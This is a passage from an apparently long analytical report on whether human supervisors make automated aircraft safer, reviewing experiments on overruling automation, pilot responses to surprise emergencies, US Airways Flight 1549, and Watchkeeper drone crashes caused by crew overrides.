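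One remedy may be to make people do part of the diagnosis. Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing faults on a ship. One aid made the diagnosis by itself, and the other required the student to enter readings from the affected systems. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. A workstation could similarly require the supervisor to enter a reading before it accepts a diversion, if there is time.

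### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Researchers disagree about whether people recover less well from a failure when the machine had been doing more of the work. Christopher Wickens and colleagues believe they do, and call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. They expect more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but to cause a larger drop in performance when it fails, partly because people have lost track of what the system is doing.

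A meta-analysis covered 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation for the same task. Nine measured how well people took over after the automation stopped. Five of these found worse recovery with more automation, and the average rank correlation was −0.34, where −1 would mean that more automation always made recovery worse. In studies where the more automated version chose actions instead of only analysing information, the correlation was −0.90. That figure seems to come from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

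Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews checked the plant's pressure relief system either manually or with one of three degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation did not handle the failure worse, and they scored better on a test of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

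Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who support the model, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation). They objected that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the computer system that helped the crews kept working. A better aid should help people deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show what happens when the aid itself breaks.

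They also criticised the awareness test for asking operators how important various readings were, since an operator could know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They objected that each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. The operators had also reported feeling more out of touch with more automation, as the model predicts.

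Some of these objections matter more than others for supervised aircraft. The lack of a routine measure matters little if the question is how often people rescue a failing system. The operators' own reports show how they felt, but the crews handled the failure no worse. The objection about what failed is much more serious. If a motor breaks while the flight software keeps working, the supervisor is in a similar position to the control-room crews. But the unsupervised failure rate includes all flights that the software would lose, and on many of those the software has itself failed or reached its limits, so the control-room study provides little evidence about them.

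Jamieson and Skraaning earlier argued that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, so designers cannot reliably predict performance in one from experiments on the other. If they are right, the same caution applies to using their power-plant result for aircraft. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings, and now consider the question open.

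The answer may also depend on whether automation gives people a reason to stay involved. Lorenz and colleagues used the capsule simulation to compare an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the second aid recovered better after a complete breakdown, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice had strong effects. Still, having a veto, which resembles a supervisor's power to override, did not make people passive in this experiment.

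The dispute matters most for remote pilots who may have to fly by hand, because many of the experiments tested whether people could resume a task manually. A supervisor without a stick or pedals never has to do this.

### Overruling a more accurate machine

To measure how often people wrongly overrule a machine, researchers need a task where they know the right answer each time. Douer and Meyer used such a task in the two experiments that accompany their formula for the human share of a decision. Participants played factory inspectors who had to accept intact items and reject defective ones. Each item appeared on screen as a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but some intact items were longer than some defective ones.

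An automatic system examined each item independently and showed a red light if it judged the item defective or a green light if it judged it intact. The participant then clicked "Accept" or "Reject" and immediately learned whether the choice was correct. Of every 50 items, 20 were defective. Participants earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

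The first experiment had 60 students from Tel Aviv University. Douer and Meyer changed how much the lengths overlapped, so that half the students had a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and half had 2.3. With a balanced threshold, someone with a d′ of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and someone with a d′ of 2.3 about 87%. Every student judged 100 items with a system of sensitivity 1 and 100 with a system of sensitivity 2.3, and only the last 50 with each system counted.

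The table gives the average results, including the human share calculated with that formula.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Best possible together | Achieved together | Ideal human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 47% | 60% |

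The weaker students scored 2.0 with the better system, which would have scored 2.3 alone. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Students who were as accurate as the better system raised the result from 2.3 to 2.6. They did not use the light perfectly either, but they had enough information of their own to make up for it.

The weaker students recognised that the second system was better. On a scale of one to seven, students on average rated its ability at 5.4 and the first system's at 3.9. But the weaker students should have demanded much stronger evidence to reject an item with a green light than one with a red light, and they made only about half the ideal adjustment. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. The instructions may also have contributed to the small adjustment. They told students to compare two systems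 that the factory might buy, which gave them a reason to keep testing a system instead of relying on it.

The second experiment had 30 students, all with a sensitivity of 1, and two systems with a sensitivity of 2.3. One system was balanced, like the accurate system in the first experiment, and produced almost the same result, with the students again reaching 2.0. The other was set to show a red light at the slightest sign of a defect. It flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. With this system, the students reached only 1.0, although 1.4 was possible.

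A green light is like an aircraft reporting no problem, and rejecting a green-lit item is like intervening. The students' average thresholds give a rough estimate of how often they did this. In 1,000 items, the balanced system would give a green light to about 522 intact items and 52 defective ones. The students would reject about 16 of these defective items and 35 of the intact ones. Each correct rejection gains three points, because a loss of two becomes a gain of one, and each mistaken rejection loses two. Overruling the green light would therefore gain 48 points and lose 70. An ideal student with the same eyesight would overrule it only about eight times, half of them correctly, for a net gain of about four points.

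The over-cautious system's green light was right 99% of the time, compared with 91% for the balanced system, so an ideal student would almost never overrule it. Yet the thresholds imply that students rejected about 14% of the intact items that had a green light, compared with 7% for the balanced system. For every 1,000 items, they would wrongly reject nearly 30 intact ones and catch less than one defective one.

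As aircraft become more reliable, human supervisors become harmful only if their mistaken interventions decline more slowly than the aircraft's failures. In this experiment, failures despite a green light became much rarer, but the students overruled the light more often.

But the experiment does not show that this would happen with a reliable aircraft. The over-cautious system raised many false alarms, which probably reduced the students' trust in its green lights as well. They rated its ability at 3.6, compared with 5.9 for the balanced system, although the two were equally sensitive. They also saw only about 20 green lights in 100 items, too few to learn that 99% were correct. Supervisors would have more reason to trust an aircraft after watching thousands of uneventful flights, though they might behave more like the students if its alarm often sounded for no reason.

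### Combining people with AI

The factory task fits a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together led to losses on tasks that involved making decisions and gains on tasks that involved creating something.

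If the person was better than the AI, the combination could do worse than the person and still beat the AI. In these results, adding a person reduced performance where the AI was better alone. Where the AI was not better, the combination did better than either alone.

When a person and an AI disagree, siding with the less accurate one at random makes the result worse. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70% correctly, with unrelated errors. They disagree on 34% of the questions. If the person overrides the AI in a random fifth of those disagreements, the pair is right 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. The pair is also right 86% of the time if the accuracies are swapped and the person defers to the AI in a random fifth of disagreements.

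Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI, which suggests that those people could tell, to some extent, when to accept its answer. Where the AI was better, people apparently could not tell well enough when it was wrong. This fits the view that a supervisor needs knowledge the aircraft lacks, and that authority to override is of little use without it.

Wilson and colleagues infer that better AI may lead to worse outcomes. The split doesn't fully support this inference, because it compares different studies instead of following the same people as their AI improves. In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, the weaker students reached a sensitivity of only 1.1 with the poor system but 2.0 with the good one, even though the good system would have done better without them. Similarly, an airline's accident rate could fall after a software update even if its supervisors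 went from preventing accidents to causing them.

Some experiments also require a decision in every case, such as an inspector clicking "Accept" or "Reject" for each item. A supervisor can leave the aircraft in control by doing nothing. Having to decide may encourage people to rely on their own judgement, so these experiments could exaggerate how often a supervisor would intervene.

### From laboratory errors to accidents

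In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for human oversight. They warn that overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Laboratory scores cannot show whether oversight of aircraft meets that standard, because failures are far more common in the laboratory and mistakes there have different consequences.

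The students with the balanced system rescued about 31% of the defective items that had a green light and wrongly rejected about 7% of the intact ones. Suppose a supervisor had the same rates and one mistaken intervention in 100 caused an accident. The break-even formula then gives a failure rate of about one in 460 flights. If an aircraft failed less often than that, the supervisor would make it more dangerous. The supervisor would also interrupt one safe flight in 15, and no air taxi company could operate that way for long.

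The students' behaviour suited a task in which 40% of the items were defective. An aircraft that fails once in a million flights fails 400,000 times less often, so people who know its failure rate should intervene less. The break-even rate depends on how much the rescue rate and the mistaken intervention rate would each fall, which the experiment cannot show.

The difference in consequences, by contrast, favors human intervention in aircraft. In the factory task, a mistake lowers the score by two-thirds as much as a rescue raises it, so the students' 35 mistakes outweighed their 16 rescues. If each rescue saved an aircraft and each mistake had a one-in-100 chance of causing a crash, the same decisions would prevent 16 accidents and cause about a third of one. Overruling a more reliable machine can therefore save lives in aircraft even if it lowers scores in the laboratory, provided that failures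 are common enough.

More trials would not easily solve the problem. The students in the first experiment made 6,000 decisions that counted. Even if none had been a mistaken rejection, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 2,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is five times the rate for the supervisor in the earlier example, who makes one mistaken intervention in 10,000 safe flights. To observe any rescues, researchers also have to make failures more common, which leads participants to expect them.

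Using students as participants may limit these findings less than it seems to. Most of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used students, but the three with experts showed no clear difference in the lumberjack effect, though three studies are too few to rule one out. Students may also resemble some future supervisors, since Wisk wants to recruit people who have never been pilots. Those supervisors would still have much more training than 50 practice items.

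Supervisors might not learn from their mistakes, however. The students found out after every item whether they had been right, but a supervisor who orders a precautionary landing may never find out whether the aircraft would have arrived safely, and could repeat the same mistake for years.

Experimenters also decide how much participants know. A student with a d′ of 1 had little to add to a system with a d′ of 2.3, whatever their attitude to it, but a supervisor who gets a call from ground staff may have decisive information that the aircraft lacks. Experiments with rectangles cannot show how often supervisors would have such information when the software is about to lose an aircraft, because that depends on the operation.

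## How well pilots handle unfamiliar emergencies

Engineers test an aircraft against the failures they can think of and fix many of those that turn up in service, so the remaining accidents should increasingly come from situations nobody planned for. If people handle such situations well, a supervisor's rescue rate could stay high, or even rise, as the aircraft improves, and the supervisor would stay useful for longer. If people handle them badly, a supervisor would be least able to help in the remaining accidents.

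### The argument from uncertainty

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) argued that the human advantage over computers grows with uncertainty. She built on a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided human work into three levels. Skill-based work is practised and automatic, such as holding an altitude. Rule-based work means finding and following a procedure, such as the checklist for an engine warning. Knowledge-based work means reasoning from what one knows when no procedure fits. Cummings added a fourth level, expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge under very different conditions.

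She wrote that computers already beat people at most flying skills because they don't tire and their sensors measure the aircraft's state precisely. At the level of rules, a computer carries out a procedure more consistently than any person, but it depends on its sensors to select the right one first. Above that level, software is brittle because it considers only the variables that its designers identified in advance and could quantify. People can draw a general conclusion from a few observations and quickly settle on a plan that is good enough.

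Cummings thought a person and a computer together were far more powerful than either alone. She cited an experiment in which one operator guided the software controlling several robots on a search task, and the results were up to 50% better than the software achieved alone. Because a search task offers few chances to crash, the experiment measured the benefit of human guidance but not the main risk of human interference.

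Her evidence about machine perception dates from 2014. She wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human sight, and that a recent program had recognised cats with only 15.8% accuracy. That example was misleading even then, because Le and colleagues had reported the figure in 2012 for sorting images into about 20,000 categories, which is much harder than spotting a cat. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so her statements can't support an argument about today's aircraft.

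The point about unforeseen variables has held up better. Software that learns from examples can now handle some situations its designers never listed, but it is hard to establish in advance which ones. Cummings made much the same argument at a later workshop. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018), she described tasks that need expertise under high uncertainty as the hardest to automate.

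Her argument applies to experts, though, not to people in general. She wrote that a pilot with thousands of trouble-free hours is less of an expert than one who dealt with many failures in the same time. She attributed the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose airspeed sensors had iced up, to pilots who lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. This is a problem for human supervision, because someone supervising an aircraft that almost never fails has very little chance to become an expert.

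### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the three test events as an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose lift. Wind shear is a sudden change in the wind.

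All 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency that matched their training, according to a summary from the journal's publisher, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies arose in ways they hadn't practised, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors. Geven's explanation was that pilots know which emergency is coming in ordinary drills, so they practise the response without practising how to recognise the need for it.

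Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether the unfamiliar versions had surprised the pilots. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) did check this in their experiment, *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Their 20 airline pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. The pilots first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, including four stalls. Each pilot then faced one further stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half of them had the unexpected stall first.

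To make the stall surprising, the experimenters told the pilots that they had moved on to a study of sensory illusions. They asked each pilot to prepare for a climb and notice how it felt. Then they asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale printed beside the throttle, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the instruments. At that moment, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the trim, which sets the aircraft's resting pitch, moved nose-up. In the other condition, the experimenters told the pilots that a stall would follow soon after they passed a landmark.

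The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each of four criteria taken from the recommended recovery procedure.

| Step | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push down promptly and long enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

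Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised than when prepared, and none met more. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of the delay was probably due to pilots looking away from the instruments. Every pilot still recovered, and none came near the aircraft's safety limits. They lost about 1,700 feet on average when surprised and 1,500 when prepared. Counting procedural errors would therefore overstate how many of these flights would have crashed because of surprise. However, pilots flying close to the ground would not have had that much height to lose in either condition.

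The results favour automation for emergencies that have a known remedy. Software that detects a stall and pushes the nose down will do so just as fast whether or not the stall was announced beforehand. But Cummings's claim concerns emergencies with no known remedy. A stall is among the best understood emergencies in aviation, and neither experiment required pilots to invent a solution.

Both do show what happens before a pilot can start inventing a solution. Landman and colleagues describe it as reframing. The pilot has to replace one understanding of the situation with another, which takes effort and which stress can disrupt. One of their pilots said that he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and "had to switch". An emergency that nobody has seen before would presumably take longer to understand than a stall.

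Training can help pilots handle unfamiliar emergencies. Landman (2018) found that pilots who had trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in an unexpected situation than those who had trained conventionally. In a study published by EASA, the European aviation regulator, airline pilots learned a technique for managing startle, and those who applied it collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. Airlines could give the same training to ground supervisors, who would need it more than pilots because they would have little else to learn from.

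### Emergencies outside the textbook

Many real emergencies are ones that no simulator instructor would set. In *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) report a NASA review of 107 emergencies and abnormal situations submitted to a confidential US reporting system. They called 22 of them "textbook" cases, which generally involve one malfunction for which crews have a good checklist and plenty of simulator practice.

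Crews handled 19 of the 22 textbook cases well, but only six of the other 85. In one textbook case, a pilot shut down an engine for the first time in 20 years of flying and wrote afterwards that it felt as if he or she had done it a thousand times.

In these reports, 86% of textbook emergencies were handled well, compared with 7% of the others. This gap doesn't show that pilots improvise badly. People file the reports voluntarily, usually because something went wrong, so a crew that improvised well may have had no reason to file one. Burian and colleagues warn that the counts do not represent aviation as a whole. Their "not handled well" category also includes mistakes by people other than the pilots, and faults in checklists and other materials. A badly handled emergency also rarely ends in an accident, so pilots could have saved a large share of the flights that would otherwise have crashed,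 even if they handled nearly all of those emergencies badly.

The review does support a weaker point, that practice on standard failures carries over poorly to others. Burian and colleagues explain that this is because crews in training rarely or never face a problem without a checklist, and the checklist always works, so the warning light goes out or the engine fire stops. Instructors often reset the simulator before the crew has finished handling one fault, to fit in the next. Real emergencies also bring several failures at once, other traffic, bad weather and people asking questions over the radio.

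In April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and the crew landed the plane 13 minutes later. They estimated that they had completed all or much of 17 checklists in that time, mostly from memory. One recalled having time to open the printed checklists only twice. No designer had written a procedure for that combination of problems, so the pilots assembled one from parts they knew.

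In 1996 a blocked airspeed sensor gave the autopilot of a Boeing 757 false readings. The autopilot raised the nose by 18 degrees while the automatic throttle cut the power. The pilots received warnings that they were flying both too fast and too slowly. They agreed that the backup airspeed indicator was correct but never tried to fly the aircraft by hand using it, and the aircraft crashed. Human backup is supposed to protect against this kind of software failure, and the pilots had correct, independent information, but they could not use it in the confusion. A supervisor with information the aircraft lacks therefore has a chance of saving it, but may still fail.

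Pilots may also be unsure whether there is an emergency at all. Burian and colleagues cite a count of smoke alarms in US aircraft cargo holds between 1994 and 1999, in which there were 200 false alarms for every real one. If crews diverted for every alarm, nearly all the diversions would be needless. But suppose every real fire would destroy the aircraft unless it diverted, and diverting always saved it. Diverting for every alarm would then prevent more accidents than it caused as long as fewer than one needless diversion in 200 ended in an accident. If only one real fire in ten would destroy the aircraft, the limit would be one in 2,000. The actual risk of diverting depends on things like unfamiliar airports and evacuations, which Burian and colleagues list among the dangers.

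When a smoke alarm sounds, a person adds safety only if they can judge better than the alarm whether the smoke is real. Pilots on board can look and smell for smoke, but they can't always tell whether there is a fire. The crew of Swissair Flight 111, which crashed in 1998, could not tell at first whether an odd smell and a small cloud came from a fire or from the air conditioning.

### Flights that pilots keep safe

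Accident and incident reports focus on flights where something went wrong. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues at NASA (2019) argue that this has distorted the debate, because the industry collects large amounts of data on human failures and almost none on human successes. Analysts blame human error for up to 80% of accidents, and some companies have concluded that removing the humans will make flying safer. Without knowing what people contribute, the researchers write, any estimate of how safe an autonomous system would be is "incomplete and inherently suspect".

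The researchers looked for those contributions in interviews with pilots and controllers and in flight data. Many were undramatic. In one recorded flight, the crew reset the target speed early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. In another, the crew slowed the descent for the same reason. Pilots told the researchers they saw such adjustments as part of the job and didn't report them. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, another paper from NASA's archive, likewise contrasts a few celebrated "heroic saves" with a far larger number of everyday contributions.

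Holbrook and colleagues also describe an analysis of over 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the published arrival route and its altitudes. The flight tracks did not show why the others deviated, but some may have needed to, for instance to avoid storms. If many did, software that followed published routes exactly would often stay on them when crews and controllers would have good reason to deviate.

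The most quoted number in this literature comes from a US working group on cockpit automation, which reported that 20% of flights have an aircraft malfunction that the crew must deal with. NASA slides combine this with figures for jet airliners from 2007 to 2016, when there were 244 million departures and 388 accidents. The slides count 20% of the departures, about 48.8 million, as flights that ended safely after pilots intervened, and attribute 80% of the accidents, or 310, to people. In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, divides the first number by the second and concludes that pilots kept a flight safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

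Most malfunctions are much too minor to cause a crash, but that conclusion treats every one a pilot handled as an accident prevented. If it were right, one airliner in five would crash without its pilots' skill at handling malfunctions. Burian and colleagues open their paper with a typical malfunction, in which a warning appears for the system that draws air from the engines, the first officer reads out the checklist, and the flight continues uneventfully.

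Such a flight counts as a rescue in the break-even calculation only if the automation was about to lose the aircraft, and it may not have been. Some faults would have been harmless if ignored. Others need a response that software could give just as well, such as closing a valve. Many faults on today's airliners need a pilot only because the designers knew one would be there and gave them the task, so an autonomous aircraft might handle the same faults by itself.

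If pilots intervened on 48.8 million flights and caused 310 accidents, they prevented more accidents than they caused as long as more than one in 157,000 of those interventions saved an aircraft. That is almost certainly true for existing airliners, but nobody knows whether it would be true for an aircraft designed to fly itself. If its software coped with all but one malfunction in a million, the same number of flights would produce about 49 accidents from malfunctions, far fewer than the 310 blamed on people.

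Even that comparison is unfair to supervisors, because the 310 accidents include errors that pilots made while flying by hand with no malfunction. A supervisor who can only order a diversion could not make many of those errors. The count of routine saves therefore shows that crews do a great deal of useful work, but we cannot derive r or c for a supervised aircraft from it.

### US Airways Flight 1549

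The best-known example of human judgement in an unfamiliar emergency took place over New York on 15 January 2009. An Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, considered returning to LaGuardia or gliding to Teterboro in New Jersey, decided he could reach neither, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

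Cummings classes the decision as knowledge-based behaviour. Captain Sullenberger quickly simulated the glide in his head, using what he knew of the aircraft and its surroundings. Existing procedures gave limited help. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (2010), Airbus had designed the checklist for a double engine failure for use at high altitudes, and the crew did not have time to finish it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. The investigators credited this with keeping the electrical supply and the full set of flight-control protections working.

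Those controls helped a good deal. Cummings points out that after a complete engine failure the A320's computers trim the aircraft, calculate the ideal glide speed and adjust the pitch for landing, all of which are hard for a pilot to keep up by hand. She also mentions a button that seals the aircraft's openings before it enters the water, which is a weaker example because the crew never got as far as pressing it. But she is right that the pilot chose where to go and the software helped the aircraft get there under control.

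To find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway, the investigators had pilots try it in a simulator. In 15 usable runs, the pilot turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed, and eight of these runs succeeded. The odds seemed to vary with the runway. Five of seven attempts succeeded at one LaGuardia runway, two of six at another, and one of two at a Teterboro runway. A further attempt failed when the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide what to do.

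At around 200 knots, an aircraft travels almost two nautical miles in 35 seconds, and without thrust it can't regain the height it loses. The pilots in the simulator knew exactly what was about to happen, so their immediate turns are weak evidence of what Sullenberger could have done, but they do indicate what a fast automatic planner might have gained. Engine sensors can detect a loss of thrust at once, and a computer can keep calculating which runways are within gliding distance throughout the flight, so it could have selected one before the geese hit. Boeing's planned air taxi will make a similar check of whether its battery has enough charge to reach its landing site.

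It isn't clear that a runway would have been the better choice. Two of the seven prepared pilots failed to land on even the most promising one, and an airliner that falls short of LaGuardia comes down in a city. The investigators concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. An automated planner would have had to compare a probable runway landing with a ditching that passengers might or might not survive, using uncertain estimates of both and allowing for possible damage to the aircraft. It could have chosen the river only if its designers had included water among the places to land.

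Engineers can now plan for a low-altitude double engine failure because the Flight 1549 accident made it a known emergency. The accident is therefore limited evidence for either side. Testing a planner on it shows that software can solve a problem after people have described it. The argument for keeping a person involved concerns emergencies that nobody has foreseen, even though they will seem just as obvious in hindsight. A fair test would give the planner and a group of pilots failures that the planner's designers had never seen, and it would count both the accidents each prevented and those each caused when nothing was wrong.

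### From the cockpit to the control room

Almost all of this evidence comes from pilots sitting in real or simulated aircraft. A supervisor on the ground cannot feel a vibration, smell smoke or look out of the window to judge whether a runway is within reach. The supervisor relies mostly on the aircraft's own sensors and lacks much of the independent information that pilots have. A camera or an intercom to the passengers could restore some of it.

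Distance from the aircraft also has an advantage. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surprise, a response to an event that doesn't fit expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening. In the study, 26 professional pilots each flew eight short simulated flights. In one, heavy cargo broke loose with a loud scraping noise and pitched the nose up. In others, lightning struck nearby, the main display went black or a false stall alarm sounded.

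While flying, the pilots also listened to a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Those who reported being more startled responded more slowly. Chen and colleagues found no significant association between surprise and response speed. The button task measured spare mental capacity, not flying quality, and a sample of 26 could easily miss a modest effect. Still, a supervisor in a quiet room will not be startled by a lightning strike 40 miles away, and will probably think more clearly as a result. But the supervisor will be about as surprised as a pilot in the cockpit, or more surprised if they were looking at another aircraft.

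Burian and colleagues report that stress narrows attention and reduces working memory, which makes it harder to combine incomplete or contradictory information. Stress impairs well-practised movements on the controls much less, so a pilot can fly by hand while working out what is wrong. A supervisor without a stick or pedals can rely only on reasoning, which stress impairs most, but may feel less stress if their own life isn't at risk.

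Lack of practice seems to weaken some flying skills more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. How well they kept the mental skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they followed what the automation was doing. This partly contradicts Bainbridge's concern that manual skills deteriorate without use. The finding is more worrying for supervisors than for pilots, because supervisors will never use the skills that lasted.

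Supervisors who had never been pilots would also lack the experience of past failures that Cummings considers the source of expertise. Varied simulator training could supply some of this experience, and a company that needs only a few supervisors for a large fleet could afford to train each of them extensively. But engineers can use the same scenarios to improve the software.

The design of the workstation also limits how far a supervisor can improvise. The pilots of the damaged 737 could do anything the aircraft was physically able to do, but a supervisor who selects routes and landing sites from a database can use only the options it contains. Such a supervisor could have sent Flight 1549 to the Hudson only if somebody had already entered the river as a landing site, and in that case the aircraft could have selected it without the supervisor.

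## Accidents that intervention caused and accidents it prevented

When a person overrides software shortly before a crash, investigators can sometimes use recorded data to work out what would have happened without the override. This is easiest with drones that fly themselves, because each human intervention reaches the aircraft as a separate, timestamped command. Several of the best-documented cases involve Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone that weighs up to half a tonne. It takes off and lands automatically, and its crew can only send it commands from a cabin on the ground.

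### Cutting the engine of a climbing drone

On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper drone WK050 touched down too far along the runway at West Wales Airport and veered to the right. Its computer failed to register the touchdown, so it automatically aborted the landing near the end of the runway, powered up the engine and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond its landing point, less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day.

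The military investigation concluded that the crew caused the accident by cutting the engine, according to BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*. If they had done nothing, the drone would have flown an automatic go-around, and they could then have ordered another approach. The computer had made an error, but the go-around was a safe response to it.

The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the investigation report with parts redacted, and BBC News does not give the pilot's reason. Cutting the engine would make sense if the drone were about to run off the end of the runway. The pilot may have believed that WK050 was still on the ground, or may have decided to cut the engine before it took off but pressed the control too late. If so, the command would have been sensible a few seconds earlier but was destructive once the drone was airborne, much as in Inagaki's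 analysis of rejected takeoffs.

The harm per mistaken intervention (c) also depends heavily on the command. In this case, c is close to one, compared with one in 100 in the earlier example, because a drone that loses its only engine at 40 feet will almost always crash. If every mistaken intervention in that example were an engine cut like this, the break-even failure rate would rise from two in a million to two in 10,000.

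### Overriding an automatic abort

Another Watchkeeper, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015 after its crew switched off a protection that had just worked twice (Defence Safety Authority, *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006*, 2016).

The drone was returning to an airfield covered in fog and low cloud. As it began its landing approach, about 360 feet up, it switched on two laser altimeters, which measure height by bouncing light off the ground. The light bounced off cloud just below the drone, so both altimeters read less than a metre. This made the software start checking for signs of touchdown, which it should do only in the last metre above the runway.

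The software detected a landing from the drone's motion rather than from a wheel sensor, because a real touchdown jolts the aircraft upwards and then drops its nose as the front wheel comes down. WK006 was slightly above its planned descent path and lowered its nose quickly to reach it. On two of its three approaches, the software registered this movement as a touchdown while the drone was more than 300 feet above the ground.

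The one remaining safeguard was that the software would abort the landing and climb if the drone was not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds. It aborted the first and second approaches, and both times the crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". After the first abort, they sent the landing command again in case the drone hadn't received it. This turned the drone towards the start of its landing route, and they had to abort manually to bring it back.

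Before the third approach, the crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected Master Override, which suppresses every automatic abort. The software again registered a false touchdown, and this time nothing cancelled it. The drone flew normally for almost another minute while its computer recorded it as on the ground. At 23 feet, where it should have begun levelling off, it pushed its nose down, as it would after a real landing to press the front wheel onto the runway. It hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

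Without the override, the software would almost certainly have aborted a third time, since it had done so twice in nearly identical conditions. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes a go-around as the normal response. But another go-around would not have landed the drone. The software might have kept aborting for as long as the cloud remained, and the crew did not expect the weather to improve soon.

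The crew had time to look for another solution. WK006 had enough fuel for about seven more hours of flight, at the average rate of use given by the Defence Safety Authority. The captain reported feeling under pressure to land within the crew's duty period, but more than three hours of it remained. Their landing slot was about to end, but no other flights were planned, so the airfield would probably have extended it. Darkness was a better reason for haste, because sunset was an hour away and the crew were not very familiar with night landings. The investigators suggested that moving the points on the landing route might reduce the risk of a false touchdown. The crew could perhaps have tried this if they had understood the cause.

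The WK006 crew selected the override five minutes before the crash, after a discussion that included someone with 435 hours of live Watchkeeper flying. They had no explanation for the aborts, and the caution on their screens did not indicate that the altimeters were reading cloud as ground.

The crew's procedures also encouraged them to distrust the automatic protections. According to their reference cards, they were to switch off a separate abort for flying too close to the ground when there was low cloud, because cloud often triggered it by mistake. That abort would have stopped all three approaches. Its warning would have been false, since the drone was hundreds of feet up, but it would also have been a sign that the altimeters were wrong.

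Watchkeeper's designers gave many of the automatic aborts their own overrides, but not the one that WK006 kept triggering. The crew could suppress it only with Master Override, which suppressed all the others too. In a presentation earlier that year, a contractor had recommended using Master Override when going around might endanger life, which was not the case here.

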